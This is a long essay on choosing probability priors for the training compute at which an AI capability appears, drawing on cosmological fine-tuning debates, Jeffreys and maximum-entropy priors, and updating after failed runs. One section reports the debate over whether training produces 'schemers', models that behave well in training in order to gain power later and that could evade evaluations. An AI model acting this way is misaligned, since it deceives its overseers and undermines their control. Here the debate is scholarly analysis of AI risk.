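Other constants are pure numbers, and some might take any positive value. The Planck scale limits a few of these indirectly, because raising them would make some particle too heavy. For the rest, Barnes drops the flat prior. Physicists expect pure numbers in fundamental equations to be fairly close to 1, partly because they tend to come from multiplying and dividing a few factors like 2 and π. A prior that favours values near 1 can cover an infinite range and still have a total probability of 1. The normalisability objection applies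 only when the range is infinite and the prior is flat, and Barnes holds that physics does not require both together.

He also takes up the physicist E. T. Jaynes's advice to treat an infinite set in probability theory only as the limit of a stated sequence of finite sets. The sequence matters because different sequences can give different probabilities. Suppose a constant has a log-uniform prior from 10^−n to 10^n. The chance that it exceeds 1 is 1/2 for every n. If the range runs from 10^−n to 10^(2n) instead, the chance is 2/3. Both ranges grow to include all positive numbers, so "log-uniform over all positive numbers" does not determine that chance.

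Colyvan and colleagues had already considered limits set by the laws of physics, and thought this version of the argument better than the usual ones. Their main objection is that a finite range doesn't determine how the probability is distributed inside it. The life-permitting part is improbable only if the prior is flat, or at least low in that part, and assuming this without an independent argument begs the question. They say that if we know nothing about the distribution's shape, finding the constant in a narrow interval supports a distribution that peaks there at least as well as it supports a designer.

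An older calculation about the planets shows how much a prior's shape can matter. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli worked out how likely it was that the orbits of the six known planets would lie within about 7 degrees of one another by chance. The angle between two orbits could be at most 90 degrees, so he didn't need to invent a limit. He treated the orbits as independent and arrived at about 1 in 371,000. Bernoulli was right to doubt chance. Astronomers now think that planets form from a rotating disc of gas and dust, so their orbits should lie in nearly the same plane. But anyone who had used his flat prior to predict the next planet's orbit would have done badly, even though the range was correct.

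Barnes replies that physicists need some prior to test their theories, and that a flat prior over a finite range honestly reflects ignorance. But the need for a prior doesn't determine which one to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the preference for numbers near 1 doesn't fix a particular distribution either, although defenders of the argument can still say that every distribution consistent with that preference makes life very improbable. For T, the equivalent would be to try several distributions and see whether the answer to the practical question stays the same.

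### Accepting coarse tuning

Pruss defends the argument that McGrew and her co-authors thought absurd. He starts from the principle that widening the range of possible values makes any fixed interval less likely. If K could not exceed 1,000, the chance that it lies between 8.0 and 20.2 would be 1.22%. Removing the limit should make that chance smaller, and the same holds for any finite interval.

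He supports this with a bet. A bomb is going to explode somewhere in an infinite universe, and no place is more likely than any other. You pay $100 if it explodes within a thousand miles of Earth and receive $1 otherwise. Suppose that before deciding, you will learn whether it will explode within 10^100 miles of Earth. If it will, a thousand miles is such a tiny part of that region that you should take the bet. If it won't, you can't lose. You would bet either way, so you may as well bet without learning the answer. The same reasoning works for any finite stakes.

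No countably additive distribution fits these judgements, so Pruss proposes requiring only finite additivity, as de Finetti did. He argues that any intuition in favour of countable additivity would equally favour additivity over uncountable collections. That fails for a flat prior between 0 and 1, where each single value has probability zero but all of them together have probability 1. Timothy McGrew objected that statisticians rely on results that tend to need countable additivity, such as the central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent quantities approach a bell curve. Pruss answers that a more informative result, which states how close a finite sum must be to the bell curve, holds without countable additivity.

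Pruss admits that few people would risk 10,000 dollars to win one dollar on the claim that K is above 10^100,000. Some of this may just be dislike of risk. Otherwise, he says, the reluctance is either well founded or not. If it isn't, we should ignore it. If it is, we already give a positive probability to a finite range, and the problems with infinity disappear. (He is sceptical that we have such reasons in the case of constants, since there may be nothing that makes one constant a guide to another.)

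The reluctance is well founded for T. Few forecasters would bet at any stakes, however high, that a months-long research project needs more than 10^100,000 FLOP of training, because human brains already do such projects on a modest supply of energy. A prior that treats infinitely many orders of magnitude alike leaves out this background knowledge. Forecasters of T therefore have no need to give up countable additivity.

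Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, returns to ordinary probability theory. Regularity is the principle that everything possible should have a probability above zero. An ordinary distribution can't satisfy it for every value of a continuous quantity, but Pruss argues that one can choose a distribution that preserves "enough" regularity, and that this also answers McGrew and her co-authors.

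A simple construction in that spirit starts with a numbered list of the proper priors that people could state in a language with a finite alphabet. Such a list is possible because the language has only as many descriptions as there are whole numbers. The first prior gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. The weighted sum is itself a proper prior, and it gives a positive probability to any interval that has one under at least one of the listed priors. The drawback is that this prior is no longer flat and depends on the order of the list, so the question that Colyvan and his co-authors asked about shape becomes a question about how to order the priors.

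### What could limit T

Barnes can end a physical constant's range at the Planck scale because he thinks that constants exist only within their theories, so a constant has no value where its theory stops making sense. T, the amount of compute at which a system passes a test, doesn't depend on a theory in this way. Even if we don't understand training above 10^30 FLOP, a system trained with 10^31 FLOP will still either pass the test or fail it. Giving zero probability to everything above a limit is therefore justified only if T cannot be higher than the limit, and not merely because we cannot say what happens above it.

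The largest model that lacks the capability sets the lower end of the range. This limit is slightly uncertain, because better fine-tuning might have brought out the capability in that model. Using a failed run to set the lower end already takes the failure into account, so updating on it again would count the same evidence twice.

Affordable spending limits the training runs that people can carry out, but T may be larger than any of them, because the compute a capability needs does not depend on what anyone can pay. To illustrate the spending limit, suppose that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs 500 million dollars. At the same price, the whole world's annual output, roughly 110 trillion dollars, would buy about 10^32 FLOP. Cheaper chips would raise that figure, but it gives an idea of how little room there is for spending alone to grow.

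Physical limits on computation are much higher. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum that Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Humanity uses around 6 × 10^20 joules a year. If each operation erased a single bit, that energy could power about 2 × 10^41 operations, though in practice an operation erases many more bits. At one bit per operation, the Sun's entire output could power 10^56 operations in about 24 years. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed both figures. Better algorithms also raise the limit when it is measured in effective compute. If algorithms make training a thousand times more efficient than at the reference date, 10^41 actual operations count as 10^44.

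These are again limits on runs. T could still be 10^60 FLOP, meaning that the method would work with that much compute, even though nobody could supply it. But for practical purposes, all values of T above the physical limit are the same, so a planner can treat them as one outcome and give it one probability, without deciding how likely 10^60 is compared with 10^600. This removes the endless part of the scale, which was the source of the normalisability objection, without assuming that T lies below the limit.

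To show that T itself cannot exceed some figure, one has to show that this much compute is enough. The best-known attempt starts from evolution, which produced human researchers through a process whose compute we can try to estimate. This resembles the argument that G can't be large enough to crush the rod in Cavendish's apparatus, since both start from something we know exists. The evolution argument supports a limit on T only if AI training can achieve what evolution did without using more compute, and someone who doubts this should leave some probability above the limit.

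### A separate probability for "never"

A prior that spreads all its probability over a finite range expresses certainty that T exists and lies in that range. It could be wrong in two ways. The training method might never produce the capability, however large the run, so that T has no value. Or T might exist but lie above anything that people could supply. The two come to the same thing for a planner, so let q be the probability that T does not lie below the upper limit. If the rest of the prior is log-uniform, the chance that the next run reaches T is

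(1 − q) × w/W

where w is the number of orders of magnitude that the run adds and W is the number in the whole range. For a fivefold larger run and a range of ten orders of magnitude, the chance is 7% if q is zero, 5.6% if q is 20% and 3.5% if q is 50%.

Leaving out q distorts the forecast more as failures accumulate. Suppose the prior is log-uniform from 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP, and developers have reached 10^35 without seeing the capability. All the probability now lies in the last order of magnitude, so the chance that a fivefold larger run succeeds is 70%. That is ten times the chance for a fivefold increase at the start, despite nine orders of magnitude of failure, because the prior did not allow for the possibility that the method doesn't work. If q was 20% at the start, the chance is now 0.056/(0.08 + 0.2), or 20%, and the probability of "never" has risen to 71%.

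The figure for q should not include the chance that people stop building larger models because of a war, a treaty or a lack of money. Those events would keep the largest run below T without raising T. Including them in q and allowing for them again when forecasting dates would count them twice.

I know of no formula for q, and treating the possibilities equally is a poor guide because the result depends on how we divide them. "Within range" gets a probability of one half if the only alternative is "never", but one third if we split "never" into "the method can't do it" and "it needs too much compute". It seems better to argue from what we know. The existence of human researchers shows that the ability is physically possible, though it is weaker evidence that a given training method could produce it.

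### How much the upper limit matters

Suppose T has a log-uniform prior between 10^26 and 10^U FLOP. The probability that T lies within the first three orders of magnitude, below 10^29 FLOP, is then 3/(U − 26).

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude in the range | Chance that T is below 10^29 | The same if q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 10 | 30% | 24% |
| 10^41 | 15 | 20% | 16% |
| 10^56 | 30 | 10% | 8% |
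| 10^126 | 100 | 3% | 2.4% |
| None | Endless | 0% | 0% |

The chance falls to zero as the limit grows without bound, which is the normalisability problem again. But it varies only moderately among the limits someone might defend. Going from a year of humanity's energy use (about 10^41) to decades of the Sun's output (about 10^56) multiplies the limit by 10^15 and only halves the chance. A planner who would pay for the security measures at any chance above 5% doesn't need to settle which of the first three limits is right.

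Setting a very high limit amounts to a strong claim that T is probably far away, even though it can look modest because it rules out less. Barnes's *A Reasonable Little Question* explains that a theory has one unit of probability to distribute over the possible observations, and that a theory that spreads it thinly does worse when the evidence comes in. If T turned out to lie between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP, someone with a limit of 10^36 would have given that result 10%, and someone with a limit of 10^56 only 3.3%. The result would favour the first prior by three to one.

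Part of the trouble comes from keeping the prior flat whenever the limit moves. Suppose a forecaster has a limit of 10^36 and a q of 20%, then extends the range to 10^41. If she flattens the prior over the longer range, the chance that T is below 10^29 drops from 24% to 16%, although she has learned nothing about small values of T. She could instead estimate how much of the 20% belongs between 10^36 and 10^41. If she puts 5 percentage points there, q falls to 15% and the chance that T is below 10^29 stays at 24%.

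Someone who can't decide between the limits can also average over them. With q at zero and a third of the weight on each of 10^36, 10^41 and 10^56, the chance that T is below 10^29 is 20%. Each order of magnitude up to 10^36 gets 6.7%, each from there to 10^41 gets 3.3%, and each from there to 10^56 gets 1.1%. The average therefore declines as T grows, even though each of the three priors is flat.

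## Choosing the shape of the prior within the range

A forecaster who has fixed the range must still choose the shape of the prior, which can matter far more than the upper limit did. Suppose T lies between 10^26 and 10^36 FLOP, and set aside the chance of "never". A forecaster with no reason to favour any value could spread the probability evenly over T, over its logarithm, or over 1/T, the fraction of the job that one operation does. In this example, the next run goes from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

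| Prior is flat over | Chance that T is below 10^30 | Chance that the next run reaches T | Median of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | One in a million | 4 in 10 billion | 5 × 10^35 |
| log T | 40% | 7% | 10^31 |
| 1/T | 99.99% | 80% | 2 × 10^26 |

All three priors are proper and cover the same range, but they spread probability across it differently. A flat prior over T puts 90% of its probability in the top order of magnitude, because 90% of the numbers are there, while a flat prior over 1/T puts 90% in the bottom one. The three densities over T are constant, proportional to 1/T and proportional to 1/T².

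The same thing happens with a mixture of wine and water. Suppose we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/3 and 3, and we want the probability that it is at most 2. A flat prior over that ratio gives 62.5%. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/3 and 3, but a flat prior over it gives 94%. Requiring the prior to treat the two liquids equally rules out both of these priors but still doesn't determine a unique one. A flat prior over the percentage of wine gives 83%, and a flat prior over the logarithm of the ratio gives 82%.

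Joseph Bertrand published a geometric version in 1889. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line across the circle) is drawn at random. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing among such descriptions.

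### Indifference to scale

E. T. Jaynes thought that people should be indifferent between problems, not between events. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he wrote that anyone with the same information in two problems should assign the same prior in both. In one of his examples, two observers time the same random process with watches that run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they must use the same prior for the process's rate, even though they will write down different numbers.

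For T, imagine that one forecaster counts in FLOP and another in a smaller unit that makes every number a times as large. What the first calls T, the second calls aT, and a stretch of length dT becomes one of length a dT. They should give that stretch the same probability. If both use the density f, then

f(T) dT = f(aT) a dT, so f(T) = a f(aT)

for every positive a. Setting T = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density must be proportional to 1/T. This is the log-uniform weighting, and it also removes the conflict between T and 1/T, because a weighting that is flat over log T is flat over −log T too.

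Without limits, the weighting is improper. Jaynes accepted this and called complete ignorance of scale an idealisation. He noted that no practical problem stays the same when its scale changes from an atom to a galaxy, but the argument still gives the right form within the range where we are ignorant. With limits at 10^26 and 10^36, the weighting gives the 40% in the table.

Changing the unit doesn't change what a forecaster knows, but the argument also assumes that she would hold the same opinion if the number were a thousand times larger in the same unit. This premise is the argument's weak point, because it doesn't hold for someone who knows the size of past training runs, or roughly how much computation a brain does.

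She also has to decide which quantity has the unknown scale. If she doesn't know the scale of the exponent x, the same derivation gives a density proportional to 1/x, and the chance that T is below 10^30 becomes 44%. If she doesn't know the scale of the gap, meaning the number of orders of magnitude between 10^26 and T, the density is proportional to one over the gap. She must then also set a lower limit on the gap. If the gap is between 0.1 and 10, the chance that T is below 10^30 is 80%.

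Bertrand's problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. Here too, symmetry gives a single answer only after we specify how the chord is chosen. Jaynes argued that because nobody specified the circle's exact position, the answer must stay the same when the circle moves slightly, and that this determines the distribution. He later calculated an answer of 1/2 for straws thrown from a distance. Alon Drory replied in 2015 that the same kind of reasoning gives 1/4 if someone throws a dart to choose the chord's midpoint, and 1/3 if someone spins a pointer to choose its ends.

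### The Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed a prior that doesn't depend on how we describe the parameter. It uses the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply the probability of an experiment's results changes as the parameter θ changes:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ), where I(θ) = the expected value of (d log L / dθ)²

Here L is the likelihood. If we describe the parameter by another number φ, the chain rule gives I(φ) = I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². Hence √I(φ) dφ = √I(θ) dθ, and every interval has the same probability whether we use θ or φ. So a forecaster who uses T and one who uses 1/T get the same prior.

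They still have to agree on an experiment. If they could measure log T with an error of constant size, the Fisher information would be constant over log T and the rule would give the log-uniform prior. If the error were constant in T itself, the rule would give the flat prior over T, and the chance that T is below 10^30 would drop from 40% to one in a million.

A more realistic experiment is a training run that either produces the capability or doesn't. Suppose luck plays some part, so that a run of 10^c FLOP succeeds with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(x−c)). T = 10^x is now the compute at which a run has an even chance of success, and a run with a hundredth of that compute succeeds 12% of the time. For a yes-or-no result, the Fisher information is (dp/dx)²/(p(1 − p)), which here equals p(1 − p). The Jeffreys prior over x is therefore proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is highest at x = c, where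 T equals the compute of the planned run. Within the range from 10^26 to 10^36, the chance that T is below 10^30 is 79% if the developer plans a run of 10^27 FLOP and 10% for one of 10^34.

This rule suits a statistician who wants the data to dominate the result, because it puts the prior's weight on values the experiment can distinguish. The resulting prior doesn't make sense as a belief about T, since planning a larger run does not make the capability harder to reach. If T is a sharp threshold and chance plays no part, the likelihood jumps from zero to one at T and the rule doesn't apply.

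### Maximum entropy

The entropy of a distribution over a finite list of possibilities is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and it is highest when the probabilities are equal. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a forecaster chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those consistent with what she knows. If she knows only that one of three possibilities has probability 1/2, she assigns 1/4 to each of the other two.

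For a continuous quantity, Jaynes showed that the right formula is

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

The function m(x) is a reference measure that describes how densely the points would lie if we built up the continuous range from longer and longer finite lists. If the forecaster knows only the two ends of the range, the highest-entropy distribution is proportional to m. The chance that T is below 10^30 is then one in a million if m is flat over T, compared with 40% if m is flat over log T. Jaynes called the choice of m the shortcoming that the maximum entropy principle had suffered from, and used indifference to scale to settle it.

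The forecaster can add further knowledge as constraints. Suppose she takes m as flat over the exponent x and also knows that the average of x is 29. The prior then falls off as e^(−0.27(x−26)), and the chance that T is below 10^30 rises to 71%. She has to get that average from outside the rule. It could come from a survey of experts, but if she gets it from a distribution she already holds, she has a prior and doesn't need the rule.

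A constraint can also replace the upper limit. If x can be anything above 26 and its average is 29, the maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, which is proper and gives 74%. Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, use this to answer the normalisability objection to fine-tuning arguments. They accept the objection to flat priors but point out that other priors on an infinite range can be normalised. If a constant can take any positive value and has a finite mean μ, the maximum-entropy prior has density e^(−x/μ)/μ.

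They find the μ that makes the life-permitting interval most probable and report that probability as an upper bound, without claiming to know μ. If the interval extends a small fraction ε either side of its midpoint, the bound is about 0.74ε, whatever units the physicist uses. One of their examples has ε = 10^−60.

The method also avoids the coarse-tuning objection. For Pruss's invented constant K, the bound is 33% with the narrow life-permitting range and almost 100% with the vast one, so nobody could use the vast range to call life improbable. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues find a real case in the size of the density ripples in the early universe. For a life-permitting range of 10^−6 to 10^−5, their bound is 70%, although other writers had treated this constant as finely tuned.

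The answer depends on the assumption of a finite mean, which is hard to justify. *Sometimes size does not matter* (Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks, 2022) describes constraints as knowledge, and adds that one may know that a mean exists without knowing its value. But physicists have observed only one universe, which gives them little basis for saying that a constant's possible values have a finite mean. Some proper priors, such as the halving prior over T, don't have one. Even if the mean is finite, the prior need not be exponential. It could be a narrow bell curve centred on the life-permitting interval, which gives life a probability near 1. The bound holds only if one already accepts maximum entropy as the way to choose the shape.

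The result is also sensitive to the range and to the number of constraints. If gravity could have been repulsive, its strength could be any positive or negative number. Maximum entropy with a given mean and variance then gives a bell curve. When Díaz-Pachón and colleagues let both vary freely, the bound rose to 100%, because the curve can narrow to a spike inside the interval. The bound fell to about 0.48ε when they fixed the mean at zero because neither sign deserves preference, which is the principle of indifference again. Their alternative is to cap the ratio of the squared mean to the variance, which requires choosing the cap.

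They also propose removing the dependence on description by adding constraints until the family of priors contains the maximum-entropy distribution for each of several descriptions. This works for the descriptions included, but the forecaster still has to choose which ones to include.

An exponential prior over the exponent of T needs no upper limit, but the result then depends on the mean instead. The chance that T is below 10^30 is 74% if the mean is 3 orders of magnitude above 10^26, 33% if it is 10, and 4% if it is 100. Maximising over the mean doesn't help a planner, because a prior with a small enough mean puts nearly all its probability on the next run reaching T, which makes the bound 100%.

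### Counting possible goals

The best-known dispute over indifference in AI safety is about what goals a trained model will have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now serves nearly all of them. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers score well, so according to the "strict" counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

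Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, because training might favour one kind of model over the other. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He concedes that this is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. They consider a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the examples. Nearly all of these functions would get only about one new question in 20,000 right. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new questions, but in practice such networks learn to add.

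Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the useless functions. When the researchers rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate set of examples, it fitted its training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. The weights of such networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training must therefore heavily favour some functions over others.

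Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference. The principle works for the faces of a die because people make dice that way, but it fails for a die's possible orientations, since a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. They also consider a restricted principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who applies indifference only to the variables that explain the others. This version would support counting goals if a model had a distinct goal that caused its behaviour. They think this is unlikely, because they see a goal as a label that people put on patterns of behaviour, so the behaviour explains the goal.

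Carlsmith answered that someone who knew the problems with indifference but had no experience of neural networks should have given a sizeable probability to networks failing on new data. The success of networks on new data doesn't show that it was unreasonable to take failure seriously. Their success may also be evidence that training disfavours schemers, but that would be an argument from experience, not an objection to counting. Belrose replied that if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever one thinks about goals, and that the discussion of goals was meant only for readers who still accept some form of the principle.

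Other defenders, including the researcher Evan Hubinger, say that the addition example relies on counting functions, when the right things to count are settings of the weights. Training adjusts weights, and if simple functions such as addition correspond to far more settings than useless ones do, counting settings predicts that training will succeed. In that case the parallel fails, but it is still unclear whether schemers or honest models correspond to more settings. Schemers might, because a very simple goal is enough for a model to scheme. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" is ambiguous here, and that if it just means "likely to result from training", the argument is circular.

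The results of all these arguments depend largely on the choice of measure. Suppose we list nine long-term goals for schemers and one goal, doing the assigned task, for a non-schemer. If each goal gets equal probability, scheming gets 90%. If we split the non-schemers into models that want to finish the task, please the user or get a high score, scheming gets 75%. If we count only "schemer" and "non-schemer" as the possibilities, it gets 50%. Counting functions at least starts from a definite list, but the addition example shows that training doesn't sample evenly from it.

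A count over weights can measure the volume of a region as the probability that a random draw of starting weights lands in it, as Scherlis and Belrose did. Fan and colleagues found smaller volumes for networks trained with wrong labels, which fits the claim that functions that do badly on new data take up less of weight space. Neither result compares schemers with honest models. Training also moves the weights a long way from a random draw, so volume alone wouldn't give the probability of scheming.

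The blog post *counting arguments in ai safety* compares the problem to Bertrand's chords. Describing a future mind by its goals is like describing a chord by its midpoint, and a flat prior over one description is not flat over another. A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of minds, unless someone builds a preference for them into the measure. The author replied that a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author thinks the important question is how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours the wanted trait, and that nobody knows the answer for friendliness.

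An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues gives a small example of how the way training selects among rules can matter more than how many rules fit the data. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels largely fixed this, although a vast number of other rules would also have fitted those levels.

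The objection to the strict argument succeeds, because that argument turns a count into a probability without any reason to think that training samples evenly from the things counted. However, the success of ordinary networks on new data is weaker evidence against scheming than it seems. A schemer trying to look good would also do well on new data that resembles its training data. The hazy argument is still a reason not to put the probability of scheming near zero before looking at how training works, but it doesn't supply a number.

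The relevant quantity is the share of actual training runs, with a stated method and stated data, that produce a schemer. A developer could in principle estimate it by repeating the training many times and counting the schemers, but she would need a test that schemers can't pass by behaving well.

### Preferring the description in which known mechanisms act evenly

None of these rules picks a description from ignorance alone, so the forecaster has to use what she knows about how the quantity comes about. A sensible rule is to prefer the description in which known mechanisms act evenly, so that equal steps on the scale take about equal effort or result from about equal causes. If a waiter fills a glass with wine to a random height and tops it up with water, the percentage of wine is the natural description, and the answer to the wine puzzle is 83%. (Forecasts based on years face the same choice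 when they define what counts as one trial.)

The known mechanisms relevant to T are multiplicative. Developers increase training compute by some factor each year, and better algorithms divide the compute needed by some factor. At a constant growth rate, going from 10^27 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP takes as long as going from 10^35 to 2 × 10^35. The second step is a hundred million times larger than the first when measured in T and a hundred million times smaller when measured in 1/T, but the two are equal in log T. Since no known mechanism acts evenly on T or on 1/T, there is good reason to discard the figures of one in a million and 99.99%.

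The case for a flat prior over log T is weaker than the case for using log T. Growth in compute is evidence about how fast developers move along the scale, but not about where the threshold lies. Many estimates of T are products of several uncertain factors, such as the computation a brain does per second and the number of seconds it spends learning. The logarithms of these factors add, so the distribution over log T tends to have a hump in the middle rather than being flat. Someone who thinks today's methods are nearly good enough would instead use a prior that is highest at the lower end of the range and declines from there.

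A forecaster should therefore also report her result under at least one other description or shape that an informed person could defend. Over the range from 10^26 to 10^36, the flat prior over log T gives a 40% chance that T is below 10^30 and a 7% chance that the next run reaches it. For the same two chances, the declining prior with an average exponent of 29 gives 71% and 18%, and a bell curve centred on 10^31 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude gives 31% and 1%. A planner who would pay for the security measures at any chance above 5% should pay under the flat and declining priors but not under the bell curve. She therefore needs to investigate whether there is good evidence for concentrating probability near 10^31.

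## Updating when the threshold has not been reached

Until a capability appears, the direct evidence about its threshold T comes from training runs that failed to produce it. Each failure shows only that T is above the level reached so far. If the prior on log T is flat with no upper limit, the posterior is therefore still improper after a failure, although a measurement of T can make it proper.

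After a measurement, the likelihood has a peak, and as Barnes notes, it may be enough for the prior to be constant near that peak. After a failed run of 10^27 FLOP, the likelihood has no peak, because it is 0 for threshold exponents below 27 and 1 for all those above. Failures of larger runs only move this edge upwards.

Allowing for luck doesn't solve the problem. If a run far below the threshold nearly always fails, a thousand failures in a row are almost certain for any large enough T, so the likelihood still levels off at 1. One success would solve it, because success becomes rapidly less likely as T rises.

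Updating a proper prior means deleting the values below the level reached and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) gives the reasoning for lifetimes. A prior over how long something will last already contains a judgement about its future if it survives to a given age, so learning only that it has survived gives no reason to change that judgement. The same holds for T, so a failure never changes the odds between two values that are both still possible.

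### A prior that one failure repairs

A density proportional to 1/T² over all positive T is improper because the area under it near zero is infinite. Above any positive level C, however, the area is 1/C. One failed run of C FLOP therefore removes the infinite part and leaves a proper posterior:

P(T > t) = C/t, for t ≥ C

The median of T is 2C, and its average is infinite. T has a 1/3 chance of exceeding 3C and a 1/4 chance of exceeding 4C. This is the prior that is flat over 1/T, which gave an 80% chance that a fivefold larger run would reach T. If that run fails, the same formula applies with 5C in place of C, so the next fivefold larger run also has an 80% chance of reaching T. This prior gives nine such failures in a row a probability of about 1 in 2 million, yet someone who held it would still give the tenth run an 80% chance.

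The formula has a well-known use in forecasting how long things last. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if something has lasted for a given time, it will last at least Y times as long again with probability 1/(1 + Y). He argued that we are unlikely to observe it at a special moment, so its present age is equally likely to be any fraction of its total lifetime. Caves accepts this for something whose age we don't know. Once we know the age, the forecast depends on the prior over lifetimes, and Gott's rule follows only from the 1/T² prior. Caves considers that prior the best choice when we can't identify any natural time scale.

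In 1999 Caves listed 24 pet dogs belonging to people in his department, six of them over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves offered to bet him 1,000 dollars on each dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet. The rule ignores what is known about how long dogs live. Forecasters of T also know some relevant scales, so they have little reason to use the 1/T² prior.

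Repairing an unbounded log-uniform prior with Gott's reasoning would require treating the present level of compute as a random point between zero and T, but developers choose the size of a training run by budget and available chips. The random-point assumption would multiply the prior's density of 1/T by a likelihood of 1/T and produce the 1/T² posterior. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a case where such a likelihood is right: a house picked at random from a street of N houses has a 1/N chance of being number n. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, however, would fail just as surely if T were 10^28 as if it were 10^40. Caves rejects the corresponding derivation for lifetimes as "dead wrong".

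### How the shape of the prior governs learning

The chance that the next order of magnitude contains T is the prior probability in that interval divided by all the prior probability above the level reached. Whether failures raise or lower this chance therefore depends on the prior's shape. The table compares four priors that start at 10^24 FLOP.

| Prior | Next order of magnitude at the start | After failures up to 10^27 | After failures up to 10^34 |
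|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform to 10^41 | 5.9% | 7.1% | 14% |
| The same, with a 20% chance of "never" | 4.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| Density proportional to 1/T² | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Constant but unknown rate | 37% | 23% | 9% |

Under the log-uniform prior, the chance rises from 1/17 at the start to 1/14 at 10^27 because fewer places remain where T could be. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same effect in a search for a letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers and is equally likely to be in any of them, so the chance that it is in the first drawer is 10%. After four empty drawers, the chance for the next one is 17%, while the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 67%. After seven, both chances are 33%.

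If n is the number of drawers, L the initial chance that the letter is in the desk, and i the number of empty drawers so far, then

chance for the next drawer = L/(n − iL)

chance that the letter is in the desk = L(n − i)/(n − iL)

The second row of the table uses the first formula with n = 17 and L = 0.8. After failures up to 10^34, the chance that T lies below 10^41 falls from 80% to 62%. So a forecaster can, without contradiction, become more worried about the next run and more doubtful that the method will ever work.

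The last row assumes that T has the same chance of turning up in each new order of magnitude, given that it has not turned up before, but that the forecaster doesn't know this chance. Ord works out the equivalent case for lifetimes. Let k be the rate per order of magnitude, so that the probability of getting through y orders without reaching T is e^(−ky). If the prior over k is flat between 0 and 1, the average over k is

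P(no success in y orders of magnitude) = (1 − e^(−y))/y

Failures are evidence against high rates, so the forecast for the next order of magnitude falls, even though the rate itself never changes. For large y, the forecast is about 1/(y + 1). Ord adds that this holds only if k could be arbitrarily close to zero. If the forecaster is sure that k is at least 0.1, her forecast for the next order of magnitude will never fall below about 10%.

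The same record of failures can justify concluding either that success must be close or that it is unlikely. The first conclusion requires a prior with a firm upper limit on the threshold, and the second requires serious doubt about whether more compute helps. Anyone who holds either view should defend the assumption behind it, because the failures alone don't support one view over the other.

### No successes in n tests

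Evaluators face a related problem when they run one test many times and the model never succeeds. Let p be the chance of success on a single attempt. The usual prior for p is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). If r of n independent attempts succeed, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r), and its mean is (a + r)/(a + b + n). The prior has the same effect as adding a + b attempts to the data, a of them successful.

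Statisticians have proposed at least three values of a and b to represent ignorance. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out that each gives a flat prior on a different scale. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) is flat over p, the Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5) is flat over the arcsine of 2p − 1, and the Haldane prior (a = b = 0) is flat over the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). After 100 failures and no successes, they give these results:

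| Prior | Mean of p | 95% upper limit on p | Chance of a success in the next 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98% | 2.9% | 91% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 1.9% | 70% |
| Haldane | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

(The uniform prior's mean of 1/(n + 2) is Laplace's rule of succession.)

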